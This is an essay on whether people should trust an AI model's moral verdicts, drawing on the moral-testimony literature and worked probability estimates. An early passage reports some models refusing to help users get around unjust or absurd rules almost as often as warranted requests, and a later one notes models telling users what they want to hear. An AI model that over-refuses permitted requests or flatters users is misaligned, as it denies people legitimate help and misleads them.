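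Lazar and Menghang Zhu also re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for marking analyses of moral dilemmas. The best models had scored only 60% to 70%, but there were no human scores for comparison. When Lazar and Zhu gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, the models' scores rose as high as 89%. When they removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria, the models' scores on the original task also improved significantly. Lazar concludes that developers have solved or could solve the problem of reasoning about individual written cases.

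These results give the labellers a reason to read a good model's arguments about the promise. They are not evidence that its verdict is better than theirs, because well-argued cases for keeping the promise and for breaking it could both count as competent.

Lazar also reports weaknesses. His group tested whether models would help users get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests almost as often as requests that they had good reason to refuse, while xAI's Grok tended to help with both. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were better at distinguishing between the two kinds of request.

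Another experiment tested whether a model's values are coherent. The researchers wrote 100 series of seven outcomes, each clearly better than the one before, such as a policy saving more and more lives. The models then chose between each outcome and 30 unrelated ones. A model with coherent values should choose the better outcomes in a series more often. On the researchers' measure of coherence, a model with only pretraining scored 10%, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%.

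Models were more coherent on subjects close to those covered when developers train them to behave well. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a stable character only near the cases it covers, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the mixture of outlooks it absorbed in pretraining. His group has not tested this yet. If he is right, a model could be reliable about ordinary broken promises but much less reliable in a rare case like the dying brother's, where people are more likely to want its advice.

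## Whether people can tell that a model judges better than they do

A company worried about how its model handles rare cases could test it on some. Easy cases wouldn't show whether the model judges better than the labellers, who already get those right, and nobody has an answer key for the hard ones. When the model marks breaking the promise to the dying brother as "not wrong", it may be responding to something the labellers missed, or its training may have gone wrong. The output is the same either way. Li and Cai's pair of situations illustrates that collecting more verdicts without the right answers won't necessarily show which has happened.

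### McGrath's missing check

Sarah McGrath argues that people have the same difficulty with human moral experts. She explains why in an interview on *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. People can check whether a weather app is reliable by going outside to see whether it is raining. A customer who knows nothing about making shoes can still tell a good cobbler by whether his shoes are comfortable and last a long time. But to tell whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, is a better moral judge than Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, people have to use their own moral judgment, which is not an independent check.

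The people who most need help with moral judgment have the most trouble recognizing a good adviser. Pierson points out that someone with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share her mistakes, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good navigator.

McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) turns people's doubts about moral experts into a problem for moral realists. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* lays out the argument in steps:

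1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to someone on a purely moral question does seem suspicious.
4. Therefore, moral realism is false.

The missing check gives realists a reason to reject the second step. Moral experts might exist even though nobody can reliably identify them, and it would then make sense to be suspicious of anyone who claimed to be one. McGrath now tells Pierson and Gibert that she sees nothing wrong in principle with moral deference and that the difficulty is identifying the experts.

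Some anti-realists seem to have an easier explanation of why people are suspicious of moral deference. Early emotivists thought that "abortion is wrong" means something like "boo to abortion", and nobody can be an expert on what to boo. McGrath replies that this would explain the suspicion only if people believed emotivism. Sports fans know that "hooray for the Yankees" states no fact, but most people argue about abortion as if there were a right answer. More sophisticated anti-realists try to make sense of such arguments by allowing that moral judgments can be mistaken. But then they, like realists, have to explain why some people wouldn't be better than others at avoiding mistakes. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* extends the puzzle to Korsgaard's theory, on which moral answers depend on what any agent must be committed to, not on which agent one asks.

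If a relativist equates wrongness with the majority's disapproval, a poll would be an independent check on a model's moral judgments, but no model could then judge better than the majority. If a model can judge better than nearly all its labellers, as other views allow, the labellers still need some way to find out whether it does.

### Replies to McGrath

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that the demand for an independent check is too strong. A person who needed one before trusting a friend's moral judgment would also need one before trusting her own. She also can't check other people's eyesight without relying on her own senses, or their mathematics without relying on her own reasoning or that of mathematicians she trusts. In Sliwa's view, she needs only a reason to think that her friend is reliable on the question at hand. For example, the friend may have judged well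 before, have no stake in the outcome, or have had more practice with such questions, as a senior doctor has with X-rays. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva, 2022) similarly says that nobody needs a certificate in moral expertise, because most people know someone who reasons better than they do about at least some moral matters.

These replies work better for friends than for models, because a labeller has some idea of how her friend learned to judge and where that friend is likely to go wrong. If she can check neither her own judgment nor the model's, she has no reason to replace her verdict with the model's.

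Sliwa also excludes controversial questions. If experts are split over whether a painting is a real Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert she asks. Fileva argues that this leaves it unclear when anyone should rely on moral testimony, because people who need it on obvious questions have something wrong with their moral reasoning, and Sliwa thinks it is unreliable on controversial ones. Sliwa's own examples suggest that people could rely on it for questions that are hard for them but don't divide society. One couple wonders whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding, which is hard for them to judge because they would benefit from the money. A model might earn trust on questions like this one, but that wouldn't help much with the promise, because a Kantian and a utilitarian could disagree about it.

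Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, proposes looking for experts in one virtue at a time. Anyone who has the concept of kindness knows that helping an old lady across the street is kind, and so can notice who does such things reliably. Sreenivasan thinks it is then reasonable to trust that person about less obvious questions of kindness, because the same considerations apply and she has shown that she responds to them.

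The labellers need an argument like this, from easy cases to hard ones. It is plausible for people, whose kindness in ordinary situations usually comes from a concern for others that they also have in unusual ones. A model may have reached its easy answers another way, such as by learning what readers of an advice column would say. Sreenivasan's experts also prove themselves by acting kindly, while the model only labels descriptions. The promise also sets loyalty to one relative against mercy to another, and Sreenivasan says it remains unclear how to identify experts in what is right all things considered.

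### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose, though, that the labeller could estimate how reliable she and the model are on cases like the promise. Say she is right 80% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. The probability that the model is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19. The probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.04. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is therefore:

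0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83

Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that training went wrong and produced a model that is right only half the time. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models trained under these conditions, each giving a verdict on one case.

| | Training worked (700 models) | Training went wrong (300 models) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, labeller wrong | 133 | 30 | 163 |
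| Model wrong, labeller right | 28 | 120 | 148 |
| All disagreements | 161 | 150 | 311 |

The model is right in 163 of the 311 disagreements, so the probability that it is right falls to about 0.52. A disagreement is also evidence that training failed, because failed models contradict the labeller more often. They make up 30% of all models but produce 48% of the disagreements.

With these numbers, the labeller should stop being confident that she is right without becoming confident that the model is. Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a view of moral testimony that would allow this in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*. They give the analogy of a diner who calculates that her share of a bill is £17.88, then learns that the nine others at the table all got £17.99. It would be strange if she didn't become less sure of her sum. Her companions' answers are higher-order evidence, meaning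 evidence about whether she has reasoned well. Lee and colleagues argue that most objections to adopting a moral belief on someone's word don't apply to becoming less confident for this reason. The labeller could stop believing that breaking the promise is wrong without coming to believe that it is permissible.

To do better than 0.52, she needs to reduce the 30%. Success on checkable cases would reduce it if bad training made a model worse at everything, because she would soon notice that a model was right only half the time. But a model that only predicts what people would say could do just as well on easy cases as one that judges correctly.

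Suppose checking the model on easy cases would expose half of the failures that make up the 30% chance of bad training. If the model passes, that chance falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%, and the model is right in about 63% of disagreements. If all of the possible failures affect only hard cases, the model is still right in 52% of disagreements, however many easy cases it gets right.

When the labeller and the model share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At the extreme, a successfully trained model makes mistakes only where the labeller makes them too. They then disagree in 15% of cases, and the model is right in all of them. But both are wrong in about 6% of the cases where they agree, compared with about 1% when their mistakes are independent. If training has a 30% chance of failing, and a failed model's mistakes are still independent of hers, the model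 is right in 53% of disagreements, almost the same as when all mistakes are independent. So in a disagreement, the chance of failed training affects how far she should trust the model much more than shared mistakes do. Shared mistakes do most harm when she and the model agree, because she then has no reason to check her judgment.

### Substitutes for a track record

Without an answer key for hard cases, a company could look for indirect signs of good judgment, such as *accuracy on non-moral questions*. If a model is wrong about whether the nephew would survive his operation, its verdict on the promise may be wrong too, so factual accuracy removes one source of moral error. Singer's criteria for moral expertise include being well informed, along with sound reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, and time to think. McGrath objects that students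 who paid attention in an introductory ethics course would qualify, and that professors who meet the criteria far better still disagree with one another. A bad judge could also meet the criteria. A skilled torturer knows better than most people what hurts, and a model could predict everything that would happen to the nephew while giving no weight to his suffering.

*Internal consistency* is more useful for ruling judges out than for choosing them. Pierson doubts that members of medical research review boards are moral experts, partly because different boards disagree about what counts as minimal risk. If a model's verdict on the promise changed whenever someone reworded the description, the labellers would have a similar reason to ignore it. But training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, and a model that always excused employers for breaking promises to migrant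 farm workers would be perfectly consistent.

*Agreement among separately trained models* would be strong evidence that an answer is right if the models' mistakes were independent. When three models that are each right 80% of the time all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right about 98% of the time. But models that learned from much the same writing are likely to share some mistakes. Suppose a common prejudice makes all three wrong in 10% of cases, their other mistakes are independent, and each is still right 80% of the time overall. Their unanimous answers are then right only about 86% of the time. Any one of these models is a bad judge whose prejudiced verdicts the others would confirm, and adding more models with the same prejudice can't fix this.

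A company could instead ask for reasons that people accept on reflection, which would also remove the need to defer. A labeller can check whether the reasons rest on true claims about the family, and whether she would accept the same reasoning in other cases. But a model with poor moral judgment could pass this test if it argues well enough to persuade her of either answer. The more often she would be persuaded of a wrong verdict, the weaker the evidence her being persuaded provides. Suppose the model's arguments would convince her 90% of the time when its verdict is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If she initially thought the verdict had a 52% chance of being right, finding the arguments convincing should raise that only to about 55%. If they would convince her just 30% of the time when the verdict is wrong, it should rise to about 76%. She could get some idea of how easily the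 model could persuade her of a wrong verdict by having it argue for the opposite verdict and seeing whether she finds that convincing too.

McGrath herself suggests looking at *later endorsement*. If someone has often disagreed with another person and usually come to share that person's view after more thought and experience, McGrath thinks it may be reasonable for her to expect that person to be right about their current disagreements too. Pierson and Gibert ask whether this could work for whole schools of thought. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time on the treatment of animals and the rights of women, and many utilitarians now say that people neglect future generations. McGrath agrees that such a record would count in the utilitarians' favour, though one would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. But she also imagines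 a utilitarian using it to defend killing one healthy patient so that his organs can save five others, on the grounds that critics have not yet come to see that this is right.

Later endorsement is the closest of the five to a real track record, because it includes cases in which the person and the model disagreed. But the judge may have caused the person to change their mind. McGrath observes that in the 1990s many people came to accept same-sex couples after public figures they loved came out as gay. Most people now think this change was for the better, but affection and familiarity can also make people accept something bad. A charming cult leader's followers repeatedly come to agree with him, and a model that people talked to every day might have the same effect on them.

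A company could reduce this influence by hiding the model's verdicts from labellers. The labellers would judge a set of hard cases, spend some months learning more facts and discussing the cases with one another, and then judge them again. If they usually moved closer to the hidden verdicts when they changed their minds, the model couldn't have persuaded them to do so. A model with poor judgment could still pass by predicting how opinions would change, so the test would be most convincing when labellers changed their minds because they had learned something relevant. The test would also provide little evidence about verdicts that people could never reach without help from the model.

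A model with a prejudice that nobody has yet criticised could pass all five tests. It could get its facts right, apply the prejudice consistently, agree with other models that share it, and give reasons that readers with the same prejudice would keep accepting. The tests are better at catching other failures, such as erratic answers to hard questions, so the estimate for a model that passed them should be below 30%. How far below depends on how many of the likely failures the tests would catch, which the company would have to guess.

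### Relying on AI systems as if they were experts

People who consult several models also have to decide which of them to believe. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, discusses this as part of social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another, and calls AI systems that people use as experts "pseudoexperts". The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the problem of choosing between two of them the "subject/2-AI" problem, after the older problem of a layperson choosing between two human experts. When the question is medical, a patient can at least check which system's past diagnoses turned out to be right. Someone whose two models disagree about whether to keep a promise has no comparable record to check and must rely on substitutes like those above.

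Bell also describes a dispute about how a layperson should use an expert's judgment once she has found an expert. On one view, she should add it to her other evidence, and on the other, she should let it replace her own reasoning. Replacement makes sense only if the expert is much more reliable than she is and she knows it. At 0.52, the labeller would be replacing her own reasoning with something close to chance.

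A model's output may not count as testimony. Bell explains that, on most accounts, a speaker testifies only if she intends to communicate something. He presumes that current AI systems have no intentions, though some philosophers disagree. Deference raises a similar problem, because deferring to someone usually means adopting her belief or opinion, and a model may not have one. McGrath's broad understanding of deference includes a person who concludes that eating meat is wrong from a friend's facial expression, but even then the expression conveys a view the friend holds.

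Some philosophers respond by changing the concepts. Hauswald revises the definition of an epistemic authority to include AI systems, and Ori Freiman has introduced the term "AI-testimony". Bell thinks this does little to help people decide when to rely on a system. He would rather treat AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, much as scientists use one thing as a model to reason about another. The comparison is only as good as the relevant similarities, so differences matter too, such as language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

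Whether the output is testimony affects how much evidence the labellers need. Some philosophers think that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, while others think they always need some evidence that the speaker is reliable. If the first view applies only to testimony, it doesn't cover a model's outputs. The labellers would then have to treat "not wrong" more like a reading from an instrument, which they should believe only with evidence that the instrument works. People can test a thermometer in ice water and boiling water before relying on it for temperatures in between. Easy cases can test the model in the same way only if the promise falls between them, and the labellers would need some moral judgment of their own to tell whether it does.

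## Whether it is wrong to take moral verdicts on trust

Suppose the company gets past all these difficulties. It has good evidence that the model is right about promises 95% of the time, and the labellers, who are right 80% of the time, know this. They still can't see why it would be permissible to break the promise to the dying brother. Many philosophers think that a labeller who accepted the model's verdict anyway would be falling short in some way, even though the verdict is probably right.

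The standard example is Eleanor, whom Alison Hills introduced in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor likes meat but has begun to wonder whether she ought to eat it. Rather than think the question through, she asks a friend, who says that it is wrong. Eleanor takes her word for it because the friend's judgment is usually sound. Howell replaces the friend with an imaginary phone app, Google Morals, which answers moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. He happily depends on Google Maps to get around New York, but he thinks there would be something wrong with depending on Google Morals, even for people who knew it was reliable.

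Howell's app is the better test because it rules out explanations that depend on doubts about the adviser. Sliwa thinks the trouble with Eleanor is only that she takes someone's word on a controversial question. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes the unease to a more general suspicion of deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. Neither explanation covers an app that its users know to be right. If people still object to using it, either they object to something else or they can't really imagine that the app is reliable. The second possibility is hard to exclude because everyone's reactions come from experience with human advisers of uncertain quality.

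### What a bare verdict leaves out

Hills thinks that Eleanor should be aiming for moral understanding, which her friend's word can't give her. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Understanding why an act is right or wrong takes a set of abilities as well as a true belief.
2. People develop these abilities through practice, and usually can't acquire them by being told a verdict.
3. An act has full moral worth only if someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, which takes understanding.
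4. A virtuous person also uses her own understanding to judge what is right.
5. So adults have strong reasons to think moral questions through instead of trusting a bare verdict.

The promise can illustrate the six abilities Hills lists. Suppose that breaking it is permissible because keeping it would sacrifice the nephew's health to an old grudge. A labeller who understood this could follow the explanation and repeat it in her own words. She could infer the verdict from the reason and, given the verdict, supply the reason. She could also do both in a similar case, such as one where the nephew wants the money for a car. If she had only the model's verdict of "not wrong", she wouldn't know whether to expect the same verdict about the car.

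The third premise comes from Kant, who compared two shopkeepers. Both give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first one's act has moral worth. Hills adds the case of someone who gives the right change only because someone else told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, so she thinks his act lacks moral worth too. The same would be true of the woman in the promise case if she paid for the operation only because of the model's verdict.

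Howell doubts this step. He imagines two people, Bobby and Sally, who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally seems to be acting for the right reason even though she learned it from the priest. Hills could answer that Sally still doesn't know what makes lying wrong, so she is closer to the right reason than Bobby but hasn't reached it.

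Sliwa questions how much moral worth matters here. In one of her examples, Sam sees a child drowning, can't decide whether saving her is worth ruining his expensive suit, and phones a friend, who tells him to save her. Sliwa thinks that what is badly wrong with Sam is his ignorance, not the phone call. If he had relied on his own judgment and happened to get it right, he would have deserved blame for taking a needless risk. He would have deserved even more blame if he had refused to phone because he wanted the rescue to be to his credit.

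Hills thinks that deferring is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She compares moral understanding to temperance. A virtuous person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he can't stop shouldn't copy her by having one. Similarly, people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Roger Crisp, who also bases his pessimism on the role of understanding in virtue, allows in *Moral testimony pessimism* (2014) that even a virtuous person will sometimes be right to rely on others' views.

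But an argument about ideals doesn't settle what labellers should do with a verdict they already have. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that knowledge without understanding is less than ideal, but denies that people would do better to ignore reliable testimony. A labeller who ignored the model's verdict on the promise would not understand the case any better, and would be more likely to get it wrong.

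She may not understand her own verdict either. Fileva points out that people often rely on moral intuitions they can't explain. Many think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. Philosophers still disagree about what the difference is, yet few people think it is wrong to trust these reactions. If many labellers marked breaking the promise as "wrong" simply because it felt like a betrayal, their lack of understanding gives them as much reason to doubt their own answer as to refuse the model's.

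### Beliefs that do not fit the person

Howell agrees that understanding matters but thinks it is only part of the problem. He describes Urkel, who has studied every moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his starting points from Google Morals. Once he has learned from it that needless pain is bad, he can explain and apply this as well as anyone. Ursula is not good at explaining anything and relies on other people to say why her actions are right, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. She is admirable in a way Urkel isn't, even though only he has moral understanding.

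Howell's own argument is about character:

1. A virtue is a lasting disposition to act, feel and judge in certain ways, in which the actions, feelings and judgments support one another.
2. A belief that rests on someone else's word doesn't come from the believer's own virtues, and the fitting feelings and motives may not come with it.
3. Someone who defers is therefore likely to hold moral beliefs that have little connection with the rest of her character.
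4. Other things being equal, she is a less good moral agent than if she had reached the same beliefs without deferring.

If the woman accepted the model's verdict, she might pay the hospital and still feel she had betrayed her brother. She might also keep condemning other people who broke such promises, because she wouldn't see that the verdict applied to them. Howell expects people who defer to be unpredictable in this way, in what they do and whom they blame, which makes it hard for others to trust them.

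He criticizes the person, not her decision to defer. He accepts that people should often defer, because doing something impermissible may well be worse than having an isolated belief. He also thinks the same problem can arise without an adviser. Someone who lost all her moral beliefs in an accident might learn from her old diary that she used to think abortion wrong. She would be odd to readopt that belief because it was once hers, although nobody else would be influencing her.

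Hills replies that moral beliefs not taken on trust can be isolated too. A person may "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care much about it, while someone who has been told the same thing may be moved to help. A person could also accept a verdict on trust first and develop the feelings and reasons later. Howell can accept this, because on his definition the person would then no longer be deferring. His complaint would apply mainly to people who never develop those feelings and reasons. Whether the labellers do may depend on how the model reached its verdict. They have a good chance if it applied their own values more consistently than they do, but they may never do so if it drew on a standard that none of them holds.

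### Knowledge that one ought not to use

Robert Hopkins gave a third pessimist argument in 2007. He grants that someone like Eleanor may come to know that eating meat is wrong. But on his view, as Hills describes it, a person has a right to a moral belief only if she is aware of the reasons that make it true. A bare verdict doesn't supply those reasons, so Eleanor ought not to rely on the belief. Hopkins treats this as a moral requirement, so she could violate it even if her belief met every ordinary standard of evidence.

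Some other rules forbid people to use what they know. A juror who learns of a confession that the judge has excluded may know that the defendant is guilty, but she must not vote on that basis. In Fileva's example, a scholar reviewing a manuscript shouldn't simply adopt the other reviewer's verdict, even if he knows that she is better qualified. The first rule is clearly meant to protect defendants, and the second to give the editor a second opinion.

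The labellers are under a similar rule at work. The company pays for their own judgment, and if they copied the model's answers, their labels could no longer serve as a check on the model. But that reason applies only to their job, and it is harder to see whom Hopkins's rule would protect in the case of the woman deciding about her brother's money. If she knows from the model that she may pay for the operation but isn't allowed to use that knowledge, her nephew suffers for it.

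### Ordinary advice

Sliwa thinks that strange examples have misled pessimists. In a more ordinary example, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in their class. They insist that they are only teasing her, but Susan wonders whether it has become bullying, so she asks another friend whose judgment she trusts. Susan may know exactly how the girl feels and still be unsure whether the pranks count as bullying, so she needs a moral judgment and not just more facts. Few people would criticise her for accepting her friend's answer.

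Hills tries to separate such cases from Eleanor's by distinguishing advice, which a person uses to guide her own thinking, from testimony, which she simply believes. Sliwa replies that more thinking may be what Susan should avoid. Susan asked because she was afraid of being too lenient with her friends, and if she reconsiders the answer herself, her loyalty to them may lead her to explain it away. She can't reliably correct for this loyalty, since she might overcompensate and treat harmless jokes as cruelty.

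The woman in the promise case has similar reasons to doubt herself. She loved her brother and may have taken his side in the quarrel, or she may want to keep the money. The model has no loyalty to the brother and nothing to gain. It could have learned a bias from its labels or pretraining text, but a 95% success rate would limit how often that bias could make it wrong about promises in general.

Sliwa's other reason for taking advice is that some people are better than others at telling when a moral concept applies. Karen Jones had made this point in 1999 with the example of Peter, which Hills quotes. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism but notices only the flagrant cases. When the women he lives with call some prospective housemates sexist, he can't see why, even after they point to their evidence. Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. The 1000-Word Philosophy essay *Moral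 Testimony* (2014) attributes the adviser's advantage in a similar case to more systematic experience of sexism. It contrasts this with the question about eating meat, which a person can work out as well as her friend can. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* also argues that Hills's list of abilities can't account for why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding.

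Jones's argument would apply to labellers who excuse employers for breaking promises to migrant farm workers. If these labellers have never depended on a promised wage to get through the winter, they may not see what is so bad about losing it, and they should give a lot of weight to the judgment of people who have depended on one. A model trained on farm workers' labels could give them that judgment secondhand, but labellers who could ask the workers directly would usually do better to do so, since the workers could also answer questions.

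Reasons matter even when the listener takes them on trust. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, observe that people are less troubled by someone who accepts that an act is "wrong because unjust" than by someone who accepts only that it is wrong. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further, arguing that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of deferential. Developers could fairly easily have a model give its reasons. An output such as "not wrong, because the nephew's need is urgent and the grudge is not" would give labellers a reason they could apply to the next case, although they would still be trusting the model about how much the need and the grudge count.

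Fileva thinks that pessimism can survive these examples if it is weakened to a presumption against letting someone else do one's moral reasoning, which good enough reasons can overturn. No such presumption applies to most other reasoning. Nobody minds if a diner lets a friend work out the tip just because it is convenient, but people expect her at least to try to answer a moral question herself before handing it over. Eleanor didn't try, whereas the labellers have read the case, reached a verdict and found no mistake in it. If they know that the model is more reliable, they seem to have the kind of reason that can overturn the presumption.

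### The risk to other people

Sliwa and Jones defend deference as something sensible people do. David Enoch argues, in *Moral Deference*, and *A defense of moral deference* (2014), that it is sometimes a duty:

1. Other things being equal, people are morally required to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly.
2. Sometimes a person runs the lowest risk by deferring to someone with better moral judgment.
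3. In those cases, if nothing else weighs against it, she is morally required to defer.

Suppose the labellers had to make 1,000 decisions about promises. They would get about 200 wrong if they followed their own judgment and about 50 wrong if they followed the model's. Judging for themselves might improve their understanding and character, but the 150 or so extra mistakes would mostly harm other people, such as a worker who went unpaid or a patient who went untreated. This is a strong reply to Hills and Howell, whose arguments concern what is good about the person who judges.

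But the argument doesn't always favour doing what the model labels "not wrong". With the reliabilities above, and assuming that the model and a labeller make mistakes independently, the model is right in about 83% of their disagreements. After it outputs "not wrong" about breaking the promise, there is still a 17% chance that breaking it is wrong. If the woman thinks there is only a 5% chance that *keeping* it is wrong, she runs the lower risk by keeping it, and should do so according to Enoch's first premise. She would need to ask the model whether it is wrong to leave her nephew without his operation. If it answered "wrong", the argument would favour paying.

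Enoch's argument is strongest when the model labels an act wrong before someone does it and that person has a harmless alternative. Suppose an employer sees nothing wrong with withholding a bonus he promised to a farm worker, and the model outputs "wrong". He can avoid the risk of wronging the worker by paying, and nobody will think that paying wrongs anyone. He doesn't need to understand the verdict, or even believe it, to see that he should pay.

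Although Enoch defends deference, he thinks people are right to find it a little suspect, because moral emotions should respond to particular features of an act. It is better for the woman to be moved by her nephew's pain than by the bare fact that leaving him untreated is wrong, and a verdict without reasons gives her only that fact. Enoch adds that people are uneasy about all opaque evidence on moral questions, meaning evidence that doesn't show *why* an act is wrong. A one-word label from a model is about as opaque as evidence can be. Fileva objects that people often judge without emotion and nobody minds. For example, someone can properly conclude that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without being distraught about it.

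### Believing, acting and asking why

Eleanor believes her friend, will presumably act on the belief, and asks no further questions, and someone might object to any of these. Suppose instead that she believed her friend, skipped the steak that evening, and spent the next few weekends reading about farming and animal minds. She would seem much less open to criticism, although she would have deferred just as much on the first day. Hills would approve because she was developing her abilities, and Howell would approve because the belief could become properly hers. Only Hopkins would still have to say that she had no right to the belief in the meantime.

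This suggests that much of what is wrong with the original Eleanor is that she stops thinking. It also offers an answer to Sliwa's worry about Susan, who can look for the reasons behind her friend's answer without reopening the decision. She can tell the others to leave the girl alone today and work out later exactly what made the pranks cruel.

Time pressure makes the separation more important. If the hospital must have the money by five o'clock, the woman has no time to develop any abilities, and she loses very little practice by acting on the model's verdict. She also doesn't have to believe the verdict, since she could pay because of the risk to her nephew and remain unsure whether she was entitled to. If she consulted the model about every promise for ten years, she would lose much more, because on Hills's view people learn to judge by practising. In a passage that *Becoming One's Own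 Moral Compass* quotes, Hills contrasts a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", with someone who merely has access to one. A person who uses the model in an emergency can still hope to become virtuous in this sense.

High stakes favour deference for Enoch's reason, and the interests of third parties usually do too. But the people affected by a decision also have an interest in hearing the reasons for it. If the woman breaks her promise, her brother's widow may ask why. If she answers that the model is usually right, the widow will learn that her sister-in-law was careful, but not why her husband's last wish didn't count. Howell thinks that people expect one another to be able to justify moral claims by what they take to be the relevant reasons rather than by citing an authority, and that someone who can't do this has failed them even if she is right. The woman's nephew, however,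 would probably care more about having the operation than about hearing an explanation. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that there is any distinctive puzzle about moral testimony and treats its legitimacy as partly a moral or political question. That fits this case well, since whether the woman should defer depends partly on what she owes to each of these people.

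### When the adviser is not a person

Most of the pessimists' arguments apply whether the adviser is a person or a model. Hills, Howell and Hopkins all object to the state deference leaves a person in, and a labeller who accepts "not wrong" from a model lacks the same reasons and feelings as one who accepts it from a priest. Enoch's argument also applies to models, because it requires only an adviser with more reliable judgment. Jones's argument changes the most, because Peter trusts women who have lived with sexism, whereas a language model has only learned from what such women wrote.

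For Hills, deferring to a model can differ from deferring to a friend in one further way. When Eleanor defers to a friend who understands why eating meat is wrong, she can ask for the reasons, and over time she may learn to judge as her friend does. If a model reaches the right verdict without grasping moral reasons, and nobody else can work out why the verdict is right, people could do the right thing for years without anyone understanding why. The verdicts would be no less accurate, but people would have no one to learn from.

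*Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) argues that artificial moral agents, imagined systems that choose their own ethical standards and act on them, can't be responsible for what they do. Following Aristotle, Yang says that an agent is responsible for an action only if it controls the action and knows what it is doing, including what matters morally in the situation. Such systems might have enough control, but Yang argues that recognising what matters morally takes feelings such as fear, pity and shame, which they lack. Yang concludes that people can't hand over moral judgment to them, and expects this to keep people thinking for themselves.

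The conclusion doesn't follow as easily as Yang suggests. A person can defer in making a decision and still be fully responsible for it, as the employer would be if he paid the bonus only because of the model's output. But she can't use the model the way another of Sliwa's characters uses her mother, consulting her about every hard choice so as to have someone to blame when things go wrong. If the woman in the promise case alone has to answer for her choice, she has a reason to want to understand it. She also has more reason, though, to want it to be right, and on Enoch's argument that may require her to defer.

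## Alienation from one's own moral agency

Suppose the woman in the promise case defers to the model. She asks it whether it would be wrong to leave her nephew without his operation, it outputs "wrong", and she pays the hospital. But she hardly knows her nephew, and she still feels that her word to her brother should have come first. If a friend asked why she paid, she could point only to the model's record. This is *alienation*, in which a person is cut off from the reasons and commitments on which she acts, so the act is not fully hers.

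Alienation is different from ignorance, because the woman may know from the model what she ought to do. It also differs from a lack of moral understanding. She might learn the argument for paying, explain it clearly to her brother's widow and apply it to new cases, yet still not be moved by it. Another person might keep a promise out of loyalty without being able to say why loyalty matters, and that act would be entirely her own. Alienation is also different from a loss of control, because nobody makes the woman consult the model and she could stop.

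Whether deference alienates someone may depend on what she thought beforehand. The woman was convinced she had to keep her word. Suppose her sister made the same promise and, after days of thought, still has no view. The sister also follows the model.

### George and the laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the classic example of this kind of alienation in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with small children, poor health and no work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell him to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

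Williams objects that utilitarianism requires George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever a calculation that depends largely on other people's plans goes against them. This would alienate him from his actions and from the convictions they ought to come from, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity. The objection can apply even when utilitarians get the answer right. In a companion case, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams thinks Jim probably should, but denies that the number of lives is all he has to consider.

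So a model could be right about the nephew and still damage the woman's integrity, because her loyalty to her brother plays no part in how she reaches her decision. A bare permission would do less harm, because if the model had output only that breaking the promise was "not wrong", she could have believed it and still kept her word.

Her sister has no conviction to set aside, so Williams's objection hardly applies to her. But she may lose something later, because people acquire commitments like George's partly by taking a side on hard questions and living with the result. If she asked the model every time she was unsure, she might never form such commitments.

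### Using the model as a check

Peter Railton defends a theory of the kind Williams attacked, but he looked for a way to live by it without alienation. His *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes John, who takes excellent care of his wife, Anne. When a friend admires this, John explains that people should help where they are well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne could reasonably feel hurt, because his care seems to come from a general principle rather than from love for her.

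Railton's solution is to separate what makes an act right from how a person decides what to do. He imagines another husband, Juan, who believes acts are right when they have the best consequences. Juan visits his wife because he loves her, without calculating the consequences, but he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible.

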